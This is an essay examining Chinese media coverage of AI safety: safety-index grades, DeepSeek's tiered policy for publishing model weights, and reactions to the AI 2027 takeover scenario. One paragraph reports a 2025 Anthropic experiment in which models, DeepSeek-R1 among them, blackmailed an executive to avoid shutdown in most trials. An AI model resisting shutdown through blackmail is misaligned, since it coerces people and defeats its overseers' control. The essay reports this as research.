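The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave low grades to both Chinese and Western developers. The three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba, each received an F for risk assessment and for existential safety, meaning preparation for AI that could threaten humanity. Meta, xAI and the French company Mistral also failed on existential safety, and DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral received an F overall. For harms that models already cause, Zhipu and Alibaba each received a C-, compared with a D- for Meta and a C for OpenAI. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026)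 focused on the industry as a whole and reported that the largest companies had weakened key commitments. A Chinese outlet could have used the index to criticise American companies, question Chinese ones, or do both.

### DeepSeek's rules for publishing weights

On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek posted a 12-page summary of its policy on four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. For the first time, the company said when it would withhold a model's weights. Anyone who downloads weights can modify the model and run it without the filters that DeepSeek applies on its own website. DeepSeek therefore said it would switch those filters off when testing every model it planned to publish.

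DeepSeek rates a model separately for each risk, as the Beijing News explained in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (2026). Evaluators ask what the model can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk enough. They then place the model at one of three levels.

| Level | Ability in the risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest existing open model | Pass the ordinary safety assessment |
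| L2 | At or above that model, but below the leading closed models | Further analysis, safeguards and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | Committee approval and an analysis showing an adequate safety margin |

Most of these thresholds are relative. When any company publishes a stronger open model, the ceiling for L1 rises, and a model that would have needed the committee's approval may no longer need it. DeepSeek also records the safety margin for L3 internally, so outsiders cannot check it. The committee has at least seven members, drawn from DeepSeek's management and its safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams.

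DeepSeek commissioned an outside assessment of a version of V4-Pro from Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, which published the result on November 25, according to Zhidx's *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026). Concordia had also helped write the framework from which DeepSeek took its red lines, the limits that a model's risk must not cross, so it was partly judging DeepSeek by standards it had helped to set.

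Chinese outlets covered the policy quickly and prominently. The technology outlet Zhidx published its article before midnight on the day of release. The next morning, Liu (2026) explained the rules for Yicai in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* and doubted whether companies would keep voluntary promises when safety conflicted with commercial interests. That afternoon, the news site Guancha reported in *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website, and described it from copies that users had saved. The Beijing News summarised the rules without criticism.

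All four headlines mention open source, and only Yicai's contains the word "risk". The larger news was evidently that DeepSeek might stop giving away its best models. But the articles show that Chinese media could report in detail on a leading developer's safety practices and openly question them. Xinzhiyuan's apparent absence means little, since the search took place within two days of the policy's release.

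### The AI 2027 scenario and American models

Xinzhiyuan's one traceable article on AI risk appeared on April 4, 2025, less than a day after the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published the scenario AI 2027. In it, AI companies automate their own research and produce systems far more capable than people by the end of 2027. Xinzhiyuan's headline described a "doomsday timeline" in which superintelligence takes over the world and humans become NPCs, the background characters in a video game. Sina Finance and The Paper also carried the article.

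Safety was the main subject. Xinzhiyuan quoted critics who found the forecast's scenario unscientific or unrealistic and described some of the forecasters' views as extreme. It also gave the report's length as 76 pages instead of 71, a mistake that several other Chinese accounts made.

The larger problem was that Xinzhiyuan left China out of its summary, which reduced the scenario to eight dated steps, from the most expensive AI in late 2025 to the last months of human control in December 2027. Rivalry with China drives much of the original plot. Chinese spies steal an American company's model, and in one of the two endings the United States makes a deal with a Chinese superintelligence that its makers have failed to align with their aims.

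Other Chinese writers made similar cuts. Researchers collected nine early reactions from Chinese platforms: Xinzhiyuan's article, a discussion on the question-and-answer site Zhihu, two videos and five posts. Four of the nine, including Xinzhiyuan's, left out the rivalry. The fullest accounts of China's role came from a personal blog and from a post with 24 views that presented the scenario as science fiction. The sample is too small to generalize from, but it shows that Chinese writers could discuss the subject, at least for small audiences.

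AI 2027 is about an invented American company, so the article is not evidence of how Xinzhiyuan reports real safety disputes at OpenAI or Anthropic. The searches found no article on such a dispute. An experiment that Anthropic published in 2025 would allow a fair comparison, because it included both American and Chinese models. Anthropic placed 16 models in simulated companies. In one scenario, the models could prevent their own shutdown by blackmailing an executive. Claude Opus 4 did so in 96 percent of trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 95 percent, GPT-4.1 in 80 percent and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. An article that reported the American results without R1's would suggest selective attention, although a hurried reporter might have missed R1 because Anthropic's description of the sample named five American developers and grouped the rest as "other developers".

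### Possible reasons for thin coverage

Chinese journalists have investigated AI critically, but mostly in other areas. Redian新闻's *How Does Chinese Media Write About AI?*, a repost of an article by the media researchers Ji Xiaolu and Joanne Kuai, examines 23 influential investigations published on WeChat between 2019 and 2023. Their subjects include dating apps that train users to click on the "right" profiles and delivery riders who risk their lives to meet deadlines set by an algorithm. After the report on riders spread widely, two large companies promised to change their apps. Ji and Kuai do not list all 23 investigations or mention Xinzhiyuan. The examples they name come from general magazines such as People.

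Limited disclosure by developers makes detailed reporting harder, but it explains only part of the gap, because most of the events described here were public. Chinese companies were also not always the most secretive. In December 2025 the institute's reviewers gave Zhipu and DeepSeek a C- for sharing information and Meta a D-.

Commercial ties might discourage criticism of particular developers. Since Xinzhiyuan's sources of income are unknown, there is no evidence for or against this.

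Reader demand is a more plausible explanation, though the evidence is slight. Yicai's website displays what appear to be view counts for five stories linked from Liu's article. The story about safety disputes at OpenAI and Anthropic has the fewest, 12,607, compared with 35,640 for one about DeepSeek's fundraising. But danger can attract readers if it is dramatic enough, and more easily than a table of grades or a company's testing rules can. The Zhihu discussion of AI 2027 drew more than 155,000 views, and Xinzhiyuan evidently thought a doomsday headline worth publishing within a day.

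Political limits most likely explain why the AI 2027 article left out references to China, since these were the most sensitive part of a story that Xinzhiyuan otherwise told at length. An editor could have made the cuts out of caution, without an order from above, and the original website remained accessible in China. The same limits do not easily explain Xinzhiyuan's silence about DeepSeek's safety, which Yicai and Guancha covered without apparent difficulty. They may do more to explain its handling of the American government's evaluation, because reporting the findings would mean repeating a foreign official's attack on a celebrated Chinese company.
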